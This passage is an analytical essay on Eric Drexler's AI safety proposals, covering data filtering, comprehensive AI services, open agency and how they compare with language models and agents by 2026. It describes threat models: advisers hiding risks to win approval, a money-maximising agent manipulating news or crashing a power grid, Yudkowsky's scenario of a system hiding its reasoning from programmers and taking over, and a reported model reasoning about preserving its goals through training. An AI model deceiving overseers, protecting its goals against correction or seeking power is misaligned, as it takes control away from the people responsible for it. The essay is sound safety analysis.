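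There is better evidence that developers can withhold a subject from a model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and no worse in other subjects. By one measure, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching medicine. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similar method for text related to biological weapons. One of its filters used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training.

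These results support only a weak form of knowledge metering. The researchers produced broad models that lacked one subject, whereas Drexler wanted specialists that lacked almost all of them. Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English documents.

### What a specialist could infer

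Drexler expected limits on inference to be clear in some fields and "extraordinarily hard to judge" in others. The chess experiments illustrate both. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games without checks, then showed them a check for the first time. In about two-thirds of the games, these models ranked the player's actual move above every other legal reply, almost as often as normally trained models did. Similar models without practice in replying to check put about half their probability on moves that ignored it. The models had learned from other positions which replies were good, but had only partly learned the rule that a player must deal with the check.

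The experiments also support Drexler's view that a system cannot infer arbitrary facts. When Marosi and Antal scrambled the rule so that the correct answers had nothing to do with chess, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it. But real-world facts are less arbitrary than they look. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which had read about capital cities but had not been trained to predict them, later needed a twelfth as much data to learn the true capitals as to learn a shuffled list. Ordinary text about France mentions Paris often enough to reveal that it is the capital. A developer who wants to withhold a fact may therefore have to withhold much of the text around it, as Drexler's narrow curricula would.

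Two other findings are problems for the proposal. Better models needed less data to acquire a missing skill, so a very capable specialist might learn a forbidden subject from small amounts of information leaked through its tasks. That makes it more important to restart the specialist from a fixed state. A low test score was also a poor guide to how quickly a model would learn, so an inspector who found that a specialist knew no politics could tell very little about how soon it might learn the subject. Among models that had almost none of the missing skill, ranking pairs by score correctly showed which would learn faster only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

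The leading companies train one model on as much human writing as they can, and that model can be used to discuss politics, write software and design parts, which makes it quite different from Drexler's specialists. Drexler was wrong to present distillation as a continuation of normal research practice. Broad training was an easier route to ability than he allowed for, and users wanted systems that could follow ordinary requests. His idea of starting each task from a fixed state is closer to current practice, since most language models do not change their parameters during use, although many products now save notes from one session to the next. A company could still build fixed specialists, but it would have to give up the breadth that makes its models useful.

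### Drexler's own caveats

Drexler wrote that the techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because a combination of specialized systems could have capabilities that nobody intended or could limit. He saw no sharp line between designing a circuit and planning a strategy, since both involve finding means to an end. He left open where dangerous agency begins and how wide the range of safe applications is. The Future of Humanity Institute also called that range an open question when it announced the publication.

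He also asked which safety measures fail independently of each other. Suppose three measures each fail one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But if they share a weakness, such as relying on checkers whom an AI system can deceive, they could fail together as often as one time in ten. Most of Drexler's measures limit information in some way, so one unnoticed channel might defeat several of them.

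Even an imperfect method could be useful for a while. Drexler hoped it would give researchers more time to study how to control AI and let them experiment with powerful systems, perhaps including specialized ones that could help with the control problem.

### Restricted factories and restricted AI

In both the restricted nanofactory and the 2015 AI report, the builder makes a machine safe by leaving out what it would need to do harm. Specialised parts can add up to a general system in both cases, since a general-purpose nanofactory would also consist of many mechanisms that each handle particular molecules. The sealed laboratory, which lets out only information, resembles a specialised AI system that can only return an answer. Drexler intended both sets of restrictions to gain time.

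But he does not make the connection himself. He never mentions restricted factories in his 2015 report, and refers to nanotechnology only in the note that dates his concern about AI to about 1977. In the January conversation, his only comparison of AI and APM on safety was that AI had a technical research agenda and APM had none. It is therefore an inference that he carried the idea from nanotechnology to AI. The dates make it plausible, since he described restricted factories to Open Philanthropy between giving the AI talk and publishing the report, and had held a version of the idea since 1986.

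The details are at least as likely to have come from computing, where dividing a program into modules that exchange only what they need is ordinary good practice. Drexler traced the proposal to the strategies he had described to Marvin Minsky, and he also credited early conversations with Mark Miller, who was by then at Google Research.

The parallel is also weakest where safety most depends on it. A restricted factory cannot grow a missing mechanism, and Drexler thought that adding one would take tools as powerful as the kind of factory the restrictions were meant to prevent. But an AI system that can still learn may infer what its developers left out of its training, and an outsider who obtains a copy can train it on the missing material. According to Marosi and Antal, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could match unfiltered ones after further training on medical text,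 using less than 0.2 per cent of the original amount of training text.

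## Comprehensive AI services, the 2019 argument against the single AI agent

In 2015, Drexler hoped to make AI safer largely by limiting its knowledge. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepted that a useful system might need knowledge of almost everything, and he placed more emphasis on the task people give it. He argued that AI could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligence without anyone building a single agent with large goals of its own. He called this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

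Drexler first shared the report's forty chapters as online documents between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers, and they overlap a good deal. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complains that the claims "start sounding the same after a while". But most of the chapter titles are full sentences, and a reader can put the main argument together from a handful of them.

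### General ability without a general agent

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems come from research and development. They do not grow up or evolve as animals do.
2. People value them for performing tasks. Drexler calls a task performed for a client a service, whether the client is a person or another program.
3. If AI keeps advancing, people will be able to automate any human task, one piece at a time.
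4. Developing an AI system consists of such tasks, so AI services can come to include the service of developing new services.
5. General intelligence is the open-ended ability to gain new abilities. A collection of services that can always produce the missing one has that ability, even if no single system in it does.

In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), a term he avoided because people take it to mean an agent.

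In chapter 39 Drexler suggests how such a collection could find the right service for a request. Deep-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. Developers could represent tasks and services in the same way and send each task to the service whose list is closest to the task's. The search would be fast enough, because a then-recent method could pick 100 near neighbours out of more than ten million items in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba was using that method to recommend products.

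If no service is close enough, the request passes to a slower system that trains a new one, and if that fails, to a still slower system that does AI research. Suppose a vet wants software to find fractures in X-rays of parrots. The nearest existing service may read X-rays of dogs, and a training service could adapt it with some X-rays of parrots, so the vet doesn't need a system that can also do unrelated tasks such as driving a car.

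The last step of the argument is close to a definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean "general" and counts agents as one kind of service, so the model automatically covers anything an agent could do. The disputable claims are about development. Drexler thinks services will arrive before general agents, or easily could, and that they are simpler to build and safer.

He also presents the model as both a description of how AI is developing and a recommendation to keep developing it that way. The two are harder to reconcile than he suggests. If services were the easiest and most profitable route, developers would hardly need the advice. It matters only if some of them might do better, at least for themselves, by building something else.

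### Learning, knowledge and action

Drexler thought defining superintelligence by performance, as Bostrom did, confused learning with competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler imagined an expert who could no longer form lasting memories. Such a person could still give brilliant answers without learning anything from the work.

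This separation is ordinary in software, where developers train a system, stop, and release a fixed version. Drexler's example was the self-driving car. A car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly, so the manufacturer pools the whole fleet's records, trains a new version centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. With *N* cars, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time, and the training costs 1/*N* as much per car. A thousand cars gather as much experience in a day as one car would in almost three years.

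Freezing a system before release helps with safety because engineers can test the same version that people will use, which they cannot do with a system that rewrites itself while in use. The benefit lasts only as long as developers choose to freeze their systems.

At the 2018 talk, someone asked whether a system that could both learn anything and do everything would be more useful than one with only one of these abilities. Drexler replied that the idea of training one system on everything seemed incoherent to him, and asked what reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis. He saw these as separate tasks, each with its own training. His reply assumes that broad ability needs many separate objectives, an assumption that was soon tested by the development of language models.

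Translation is his main example of wide knowledge with a narrow range of action. A good translator of a chemistry textbook has to know chemistry, and a translator of novels has to understand why people lie or make jokes. Drexler therefore expected translation systems to learn more and more about the world, perhaps more than any person knows. Yet such a system would still only receive a text, return it in another language and stop.

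He drew on Google's translation research from 2016. A single network with 278 million parameters had handled twelve language pairs almost as well as the best networks built for one pair each. It gave sentences with the same meaning similar numerical codes whatever language they were in, which suggested that it had learned something about meaning. The training examples and the measure of success were enough to keep it to its task, without a formal definition of translation or a rule against doing anything else.

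Drexler thought that a system of this kind could also help to control others. Developers could train a model on news, novels, court records and advice columns to predict whether people would approve of an action, and a planning system could consult it first. Drexler recalled in the talk that when he presented his argument at DeepMind, Shane Legg remarked that the usual disaster scenarios assume "superintelligence without common sense". The model could evaluate only the consequences that the planning system had predicted, so it would miss any other side effects.

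The translator is a good counterexample to the idea that great knowledge makes a system an agent. It is weaker evidence about how many other tasks follow the same pattern, which Drexler called an open question. Restricting a system to text also doesn't limit the effects that text can have. For example, a strategic adviser takes in and returns text, as the translator does, but may be advising people who command an army.

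### Many services and one utility function

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of such a function. People discussing AI safety had often assumed that a group of highly capable, rational systems would behave like one agent, pushing the whole world towards the outcome with the highest number.

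Drexler answered that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A machine that does nothing meets them, and so does a machine that acts only once, since it makes no second choice that could be inconsistent with the first. A translation system that prefers better translations also meets them, and its utility function need not cover anything beyond the text it is translating.

A group of consistent systems also does not have to form one large consistent system. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who each reason correctly about their own sentence will both confess, although both would be better off if neither did. A single planner who cared about both sentences would never choose that result. Drexler added that a user who deals with several systems can question a critic separately from the system whose plan it criticises, which is impossible if the two are one system. He also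 thought that developers could arrange such systems so that they would be unlikely to collude against people.

These points refute the claim that a set of services must act as one agent, but they cannot show that a particular set will not act as one. A company's departments have different tasks and often quarrel, but the company can still pursue profit quite single-mindedly.

### Why a bounded task gives little reason to seek power

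Drexler accepted Bostrom's argument that agents would seek survival and resources, but only for agents with unlimited goals, such as playing perfect chess, an example from Marvin Minsky. Bostrom also held that intelligence can serve almost any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence and stop once it has done so.

Such a system would have little use for power. For example, suppose it can earn up to 100 points for a translation and loses one point for every second it takes. A second computer might improve the translation by five points, but if acquiring one takes an hour, the system loses 3,600 points, and larger schemes would take longer and lose more.

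Drexler concluded that stronger optimisation can make an AI system safer, because well-optimised components would have no spare computing time to plan for world domination. A racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers because its designers left out everything that does not make it faster. Similarly, if developers penalise the use of computing time and memory, training should remove abilities that the task does not need. Developers could set the penalty above the real price of computing to keep a system narrow.

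The argument depends on how people write the objective. A system told to make as sure as possible that it has finished a job can always check again, and more resources would let it check more thoroughly, so even a job with a limited result could use unlimited effort. Drexler avoids this by also limiting the time and resources, but a developer has to remember to set those limits.

Training adds another difficulty because it selects systems that score well, and they may do so for reasons their developers did not intend. Pressure for efficiency might also fail to remove a drive to gain resources, as with the compact learner of 2015.

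Drexler expected the pursuit of power to continue. Companies and states already try to survive, grow and improve their technology, and AI services would help them do it. He called such tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's turning towards light, and argued that a whole economy can have them without having a will. He is right, but an arms race can kill people even if nothing in it has a will.

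### A design project in chapter 26

Engineering design seems to fit the model poorly, because a system that designs large projects has to understand the outside world, make plans and discuss them with people, the same abilities that made Bostrom's question-answering machine dangerous. In chapter 26, Drexler breaks the work into parts to see whether any of them needs an agent. His scheme resembles the one in the appendix to his 2015 report, but he now says more about what people decide and what happens before and after the design.

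Suppose a port city wants a flood barrier, and officials describe it in words and sketches. A conversational service asks about things they left out, such as whether large ships must pass and what will happen to the fish, because a model of human concerns predicts that people will care.

Services then set requirements and propose, simulate and score designs, much as they would for the cooling duct in the 2015 scheme. They discard any design that is worse than another in every respect and keep those that are better in some ways and worse in others. The officials might receive a short list with a cheap barrier that would close the port for several weeks a year and an expensive one that would keep it open. The officials have to choose because the value of an open port is a political question that no simulation can settle.

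Before construction, other services look for ways the chosen design could fail and report them to the city and its regulators. After construction, developers use monitoring records of the barrier's performance to improve the next version of the design services. Separate systems build and upgrade those services. Drexler notes that none of these components has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world.

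A good deal depends on how developers reward the service that presents the options, which Drexler takes up in chapter 25. Let *p* be the probability that a client accepts a proposal, and *v* the value of the result if the client does. Developers who reward an adviser for results are rewarding *p* × *v*, so the adviser can gain by raising *p*, for example by hiding risks. If they reward *v* alone, persuasion earns it nothing. These figures are made up to show the difference:

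| Proposal | Chance of acceptance (*p*) | Value if accepted (*v*) | *p* × *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good barrier, honestly described | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Worse barrier, oversold | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |

An adviser that maximises *p* × *v* offers the oversold barrier, and one that maximises *v* offers the good one.

The reasoning is sound, but *v* is hard to measure. The city would learn the true value of a flood barrier only after decades of storms. Developers would have to train the adviser on simulations or on people's opinions of its proposals, and using opinions would again reward persuasion.

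Drexler expects some readers to find this scheme more complicated than one very capable agent. He answers, as he did about self-improvement, that "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away". But separate services might produce a worse design. Engineers often lose information when one team hands a design to another, and a single system that understood both storms and shipping might find a barrier that none of the separate services would propose. Drexler lets convenience determine how closely the services are integrated.

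### What the model owes to engineering

Chapter 26 reads like the work of someone who has spent decades designing machines, but Drexler does not mention his own designs there. He says only that human engineers already organise design in the same general way. He credits software engineering for the services model. In the introduction, he writes that the model follows software practice in separating what a component does from how it does it, and in chapter 3 he cites decades of experience dividing large programs into modules.

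A closer parallel is Drexler's own move from the self-copying assembler to a factory of specialised machines. He had called the assembler needlessly complex, and in chapter 13 he makes much the same complaint about the general agent. He argues that it forces abilities into one independent unit when they would be easier to build and manage separately.

Drexler does not draw this comparison in the chapter, so the link is an inference, though Chapter 5 makes it more plausible. There he argues that people picture advanced AI as if it were an organism, which has to keep itself alive and learn from its own experience, but that both are optional for an engineered system. People had made the same mistake about the assembler by imagining it as a kind of germ, and in both subjects he replaced the image of a living creature with something closer to an industry.

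Drexler again argues from a possible design, as he did in *Nanosystems*. Neither that book nor the services model can establish what people will actually build.

### The risks Drexler concedes

The most direct risk in chapter 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", is that services able to build any AI system could build a dangerous agent. In chapter 12, Drexler writes that people want general agents so much that someone will probably make one "unless actively prevented". He disputes that such agents are necessary, but never says they are impossible or harmless.

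People who intend harm would have much the same services as everyone else. When someone asked in 2018 whether Google and Facebook could be trusted to align their AI, Drexler answered "Google more than Facebook". He added that he worried more about organisations' aims than about whether they could align AI with those aims. He also thought human leaders would probably learn to misuse AI undetected before an AI system learned to do so on its own, because the leaders already know that intelligence agencies are watching.

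Services can do damage without malice. One person's useful service may threaten another's job, privacy or business, and both people may have a fair claim. People may also welcome a service that harms them. Drexler mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships with users and to keep them talking for as long as possible. He wrote that it did this very well. He had no solution for such addictive services and thought they might raise intractable questions about values and policy.

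On Slate Star Codex, Alexander connects this with a concern of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. AI may be better at pursuing clear targets, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. If so, it would strengthen some of the worst tendencies in society even if nobody built an agent. Alexander writes that Drexler does not specifically discuss this. Drexler comes close in chapter 25, though, where he warns that competition will often favour advice that people like over advice that helps them.

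Drexler expected ordinary AI risks to arrive sooner than most people thought, partly because affordable computers might already be powerful enough. In chapter 40 he compares the fractions of their capacity that a machine and the brain use for similar tasks. Recognising images at about human speed took some 10 billion operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of what a $150,000 machine could do in 2017. If the brain uses about a thousandth of its capacity for similar work, the machine has 100 times the brain's capacity. The brain's share is a rough guess, but even if it were ten times smaller, the machine would still have ten times the brain's capacity.

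Drexler's main protection against dangerous agents is to have strong defences in place before such agents appear. In chapter 32 he imagines AI services staging contests between attackers and defenders to find weaknesses, and security systems with far more resources than any attacker. Surveillance would limit what untrustworthy groups could physically do. A superintelligent agent would then be one powerful actor among many. This plan requires the services to arrive before the agents and governments to agree on very extensive monitoring. Drexler mostly sets aside the politics of such an agreement.

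### Whether agents would win anyway

Several objections in Slate Star Codex are about whether services could keep up with agents. People use common sense gathered from many fields to tackle problems with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. According to Alexander, Drexler thinks a system with this kind of common sense would still be providing a service. Classifying it as a service does little to predict how it would behave.

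Agents might also be easier to train. If AI systems learn by practising in simulated worlds, somewhat as humans evolved in the real one, they might acquire drives along with their skills. Researchers were already building systems with a form of curiosity, which learned faster by seeking out new situations. Drexler had considered this in chapter 7, where he argued that human life goals do not arise from solving problems, however many a person solves, and that developers could apply a curious system's skills to bounded tasks. This was plausible in 2019, but nobody had tested it on a system with anything like human ability.

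Alexander also asks whether agency can be separated from thinking at all. Someone working on a hard problem decides where to look, what to read and whom to ask, and a system that makes such choices well may eventually beat one that only processes what it receives. The people he showed the review to still thought superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services. Many of them pointed him to essays by the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on why AI tools are likely to turn into agents.

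"Agents are great," Drexler said in 2018. "The question is what kind and for what scope." By his definition a self-driving car is an agent, since it plans and acts to reach a destination. A research system could likewise choose its own reading and stop once it had answered the question. The disagreement therefore narrows from "agents or services" to whether people will limit an agent's goal, time and resources when a competitor might get better results by relaxing those limits.

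Alexander expected pressure to build the unlimited kind eventually, and wrote that he did not understand why Drexler disagreed. Part of the reason is probably that Drexler expected AI research to move towards full automation step by step. If services could then improve AI as fast as a self-improving agent could, the agent would lose its main advantage. Alexander understated this point in his review, where he treated full automation as an odd project that would be nobody's first choice.

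Making money is a harder case for him. An investor may have no particular task in mind and just want a system that keeps finding ways to make them richer, with as little supervision as possible. Drexler described how such a system, with free access to the internet, might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He thought it possible or even likely that people would build money-maximisers, and wrote that they present "particularly difficult problems".

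A careful investor could ask for bounded services instead, such as a set of lawful trades within a fixed budget and period, but one who didn't want to be involved would still prefer the open-ended system. The title of chapter 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", is too strong because such agents might offer a great deal to their owners even if they offer little to society as a whole.

Tobias Baumann, in his *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety* (2017), which is based on early drafts, is "fairly sceptical" that people will keep control of high-level decisions and argues for much more uncertainty about AI than Drexler's texts often suggest. Drexler had conceded that speed would push people to let AI guide missiles or trade shares. He thought strategy was different, because it unfolds slowly and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.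 American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, for example, although it provides for an overwhelming response at short notice. In the talk he imagined commanders asking for plans that struck different balances between the effect on enemy forces, international opinion and the danger to civilians.

This works best when both sides have time. Each pause for approval is a disadvantage against an enemy whose systems coordinate everything at machine speed, so each side has a reason to automate slightly more than the other. Drexler allows that a leader under pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". That leader would keep formal authority but depend almost entirely on the system that wrote the menu.

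Services might also combine into an agent without anyone planning it. Suppose a company connects a forecasting service, a planning service and a purchasing service, and runs them every morning with the previous day's notes. Each service completes a bounded task and stops, but together they have a memory, a continuing goal and money to spend. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and he asked for more research on when services begin to behave like an agent.

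He expected developers to have some warning, since small failures usually come before large ones, as small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did. This is reasonable for faults that people recognise as faults, but the company in the example might be delighted with its new system and so have no reason to report it.

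## How the services model has fared against AI systems since 2019

Drexler published the services report in January 2019. OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2 came out a month later, and large language models, which he had not foreseen, went on to become the best-known form of AI. His report had led readers to expect four things:

- Specialised systems would do most of the work, each on its own kind of task.
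- Developers would train a system, stop and release a fixed version, which would keep development separate from use.
- People would make the important decisions by choosing among options that AI systems had prepared.
- Agents would be products of AI research and would not drive it.

All four describe how AI would develop, but Drexler also recommended developing it this way. The recommendation could be good even if companies ignore it. It would fail if such systems could not do the work, cost far too much or were no safer than a single agent.

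### General models and specialised work

In 2019, Drexler described an AI translator that would still be, as Slate Star Codex put it, just a translation app, however much it learned about the world. By 2023, chatbots could translate well, but they could also write software and explain a contract.

Some readers had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task. One of them, in a forum post that year, used invented figures to explain why nobody would. Suppose training a separate model for a task costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. A single task costs the same either way, but a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion with separate models and about $2 trillion with a shared one. Companies would therefore automate many tasks soon after the general model was ready, and only a few could afford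 to train one. A fault in the model might also carry over to every product that used it.

Concentration in a few companies is compatible with Drexler's model. Another participant remembered him saying that he could easily imagine the whole services economy on one floor of DeepMind's building. The use of one general model for many services is a bigger problem for him. In July 2023 he reviewed the report chapter by chapter and conceded that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single general technology now provided many different services. He also accepted that language models considerably weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought.

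Even so, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well. He argued that a general model makes specialisation easier because it needs only instructions or some extra training to take on a narrow job. In 2019 he had proposed training a model to predict what people would approve of, and he counted it as a success that language models can now do this. But a system that can predict disapproval may still act badly, and Drexler found it far from reassuring that the same models could play the part of a hostile AI.

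In June 2025 he went further and argued in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that specialists would gain ground (Drexler 2025). He reasoned that the computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more text. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Together the small models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one.

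The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the small models' knowledge doesn't overlap. Each of the 10,000 would have to learn grammar and basic reasoning before it learned any cardiology. Drexler gives another reason companies had mostly kept building general models. The people who know cardiology work in hospitals and universities, and AI companies found it cheaper to buy computing power than to coordinate with them. He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by helping the experts train models themselves.

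Drexler's best example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This is close to the services he described in 2019, except that a general model coordinates them. He accounts for this by saying that generality has itself become a specialised role. But if a general model counts as a specialist in being general, no evidence could count against the forecast. It is fairer to say that he was mostly wrong about how developers would make AI systems and about half right about how people would use them. In the same article he admits that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models could become.

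### The open agency model

In February 2023, before he reassessed the report, Drexler proposed the "open agency model", which described how a general AI model could fit into a structured process. An "agency" is an organisation that divides up its work, as a firm or a space agency does. He contrasted it with a unitary agent, which makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out itself.

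Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory. Its managers prompt several generative models with the goal, budget and deadline, and the models propose different sites and designs. The proposals aren't binding, and the company will discard most of them. Other models critique and compare the proposals. For example, the cheapest site might depend on river water that a nearby town needs in summer. The managers read the results and pick a plan, ask for changes or start again.

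Agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own budget and schedule. One agent might only arrange soil tests. Separate systems monitor the results, and if the soil is soft, the managers can change the foundations or go back to another site before they have spent much.

Drexler thinks this structure eases several of the problems Bostrom described. Changing a planning model's goal only takes a new prompt, whereas an agent with its own goal might resist the change. A plan also has to make sense to whoever carries it out, so it cannot stay hidden inside the model that produced it, and the managers can reject a plan that is poorly explained.

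A month later, Drexler argued in *Role Architectures* that dividing a job into roles need not be much trouble, even if one model could do the whole job. The same model could fill all the roles and help design them. A new role may need only a different prompt, and an extra check takes computing time rather than another salaried employee. He thought such a process could work safely with models that only "usually do approximately what we want", as long as no single proposal, judgement or action mattered too much. In January 2025, Drexler used this idea as the title of an article, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

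However, the two halves of the proposal conflict. The checks work best if the critics are independent of the planners, but copies of one model are trained on the same text and will tend to make the same mistakes. A critic with different instructions may catch a careless error in the factory plan but still miss one caused by a gap in the model's training. Using models from several companies would be safer, although they also share much of their training text.

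### Fixed models and unattended agents

The part of Drexler's model that has held up best is the separation of development from use. Companies still generally train a model and release it in a fixed form. The startup Noeri complains that most AI is "trained once and then frozen", according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, and is developing systems that keep learning after release. Noeri has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but its pitch would make no sense if fixed models were rare.

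The separation is also less complete than it looks. In 2023 Drexler pointed out that anyone could bypass it by giving a model long-term memory, and he wanted such memories to be in a form people could inspect. After a few months, an agent that keeps notes may act differently from the version its developers tested, even if its parameters have not changed.

Human choice among options has fared worse. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Clark, who works at Anthropic, describes starting several research agents before a dawn hike. They read thousands of papers and wrote reports on subjects like solar panel prices and the history of seat belts, each of which he thought would have taken him a week. Later he asked an agent to build a search system for his old newsletters. It collected the articles, installed the software and made an interface in under an hour, while he wrote an essay and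 occasionally checked its progress.

Clark chose the jobs and read the results, but he did not choose among plans for doing the jobs. Many programmers now work in a similar way. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that updates to Anthropic's Claude Code let it finish complex programming tasks with far less supervision. Some users go further. Clark's *Into the mist* (2026) describes OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network where such agents talk to each other.

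None of this refutes what Drexler said about strategy in 2019, since he was writing about high-stakes decisions with time for reflection, not choices like how to store old newsletters. But people have readily handed over routine decisions, apparently because checking each one is more trouble than it is worth, and a manager with a hundred competent agents will feel the same way about larger decisions.

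Agents have become products. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses, 99 per cent of whom said they were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" may mean very little, but the interest is widespread. The other half of Drexler's expectation has held up poorly, because agents now also do some of the research that produces new models.

### Yudkowsky's picture from 2017

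In the 2023 forum discussion, one participant argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a better forecast than Drexler. In a 2017 Facebook comment, Yudkowsky had imagined researchers training a powerful system to obey them. In his scenario, nobody can read the system's preferences, which are spread across neural networks that partly modify themselves. The programmers stop six of its attempts to hide its reasoning but miss the seventh. Someone suggests slowing down, but rival countries have stolen the code. The system eventually remakes the universe to suit a goal nobody intended.

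Without claiming that all this had happened, the participant argued that AI had become much more unified than a reader of Drexler would have expected. Copies of GPT-4, they said, had the same values and memories, received the same upgrades and showed no sign of factions. Researchers could have built an economy of separate tools, but instead there were three big laboratories with three big models.

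The original poster agreed that identical copies counted against Drexler but thought the rest of the comparison was unfair. The poster argued that it was already obvious in 2017 that neural networks would be hard to read. The poster also considered GPT-4 a bounded service, because each copy just answered its user and did not plot with the others, and said that no real training run had produced a hidden agent like the one Yudkowsky described.

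Yudkowsky and Drexler were partly talking about different things, since a million copies of a model can be very alike without working together. Yudkowsky was closer on how general a single system would become, while Drexler was closer on how AI improves. Companies develop new models through research that involves many tools and people, and no model has transformed itself during training. Neither point settles whether a future model could acquire a hidden goal, or whether its copies would then cooperate.

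### The reply in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*

Drexler's fullest recent answer is *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published on AI Prospects no later than 19 January 2026, when Clark wrote about it as a new publication. Drexler argues that compound systems, which combine several models and other software, "have become dominant", and that orchestration, in which one model hands out work to others, has become central. He says that "agentic" products organise work around tasks and do not pursue goals of their own. Because copies of the same model fill thousands of different roles, he calls the state of the art "a pool of resources, not a creature".

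Drexler gives little evidence that compound AI systems dominate. The essay quotes Berkeley researchers who wrote in 2024 that the best results "increasingly" come from compound systems, which is a weaker claim. *Orchestrating Intelligence* bases its account of industry practice on a footnote that Claude wrote from a report by another AI system. Drexler says he had not verified it and warns readers not to cite its details as facts.

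It is also unclear what would count as evidence against Drexler. A coding agent, for example, might call one large model several hundred times, along with a search tool and a program that runs tests. It is a compound system because it has many parts, but it is also an agent because the whole pursues a goal. For safety, it is more useful to ask whether the job ends and whether a person sets the next one.

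Clark's research agents pass that test, since they wrote their reports and stopped. But he also planned to build "lieutenant agents" that would assign work while he slept. Such a system would set many of its own tasks, much like the chain of services that could turn into an agent without anyone planning it. Clark credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would arrive as a collection of services, and finds much of the essay sensible. In the same newsletter, he expects to be surrounded by agents working "increasingly of their own free will".

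*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) gives some support to Drexler's view that today's agents are different in kind from living things. It separates "agentic" systems, such as those that use language models, from fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, of which the only current examples are biological. However, an AI system can do damage during a long job without being able to maintain itself.

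### Whether AI systems have drives

Yudkowsky's story depends on a system that acquires a goal and then protects it. Drexler sees no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a system. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues from what evolution and training each select for. Evolution selected whole organisms, and any that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every ability animals have evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and the model's own survival is not one of them. He compares the resulting models to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing.

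The title overstates his position. He revised and renamed the essay on 24 January 2026. Drexler (2025), in *The Resource Frame*, says that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways, and denies only that "foundational survival drives" arise by default. He calls the other cases contingent agency. For example, a model may learn self-preservation by imitating people described in its training text, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. He thinks developers can change such patterns in ways they could not change a foundational drive.

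*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, an October 2026 paper from the safety lab Apollo Research, bears on this view, although it was not a test of Drexler's essay. It reported that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

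The finding makes the title of Drexler's first version hard to defend literally. During training, a model can consider the future of its goals without anyone raising the subject. But this does not show that GLM-5.3 has a drive to survive. The reasoning was occasional, and the model appeared to care about what its developers wanted, roughly as one would expect of a system trained to please them. The reasoning also does not show that the model influenced its successors.

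The finding also doesn't show where the reasoning came from. The models may have imitated stories in which AI systems seek power. Drexler had already warned in *Role Architectures* that language models learn from such stories, and called the models "worst-case in having easily-elicited goals". The reasoning may also have come from reinforcement learning. Researchers could investigate by training similar models without these stories, or with different amounts of reinforcement learning, and comparing how often the reasoning appears.

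Either result would fit Drexler's account, because he lists both causes under contingent agency. The revision made the claim even harder to refute. In November he allowed that some selective pressures might produce foundational drives, but in the matching sentence in January he referred only to "such behaviors". His statement that developers can change these patterns is easier to test. It would be doubtful if attempts to protect goals appeared in many differently trained models, became more common as models improved and returned after developers had trained them away.

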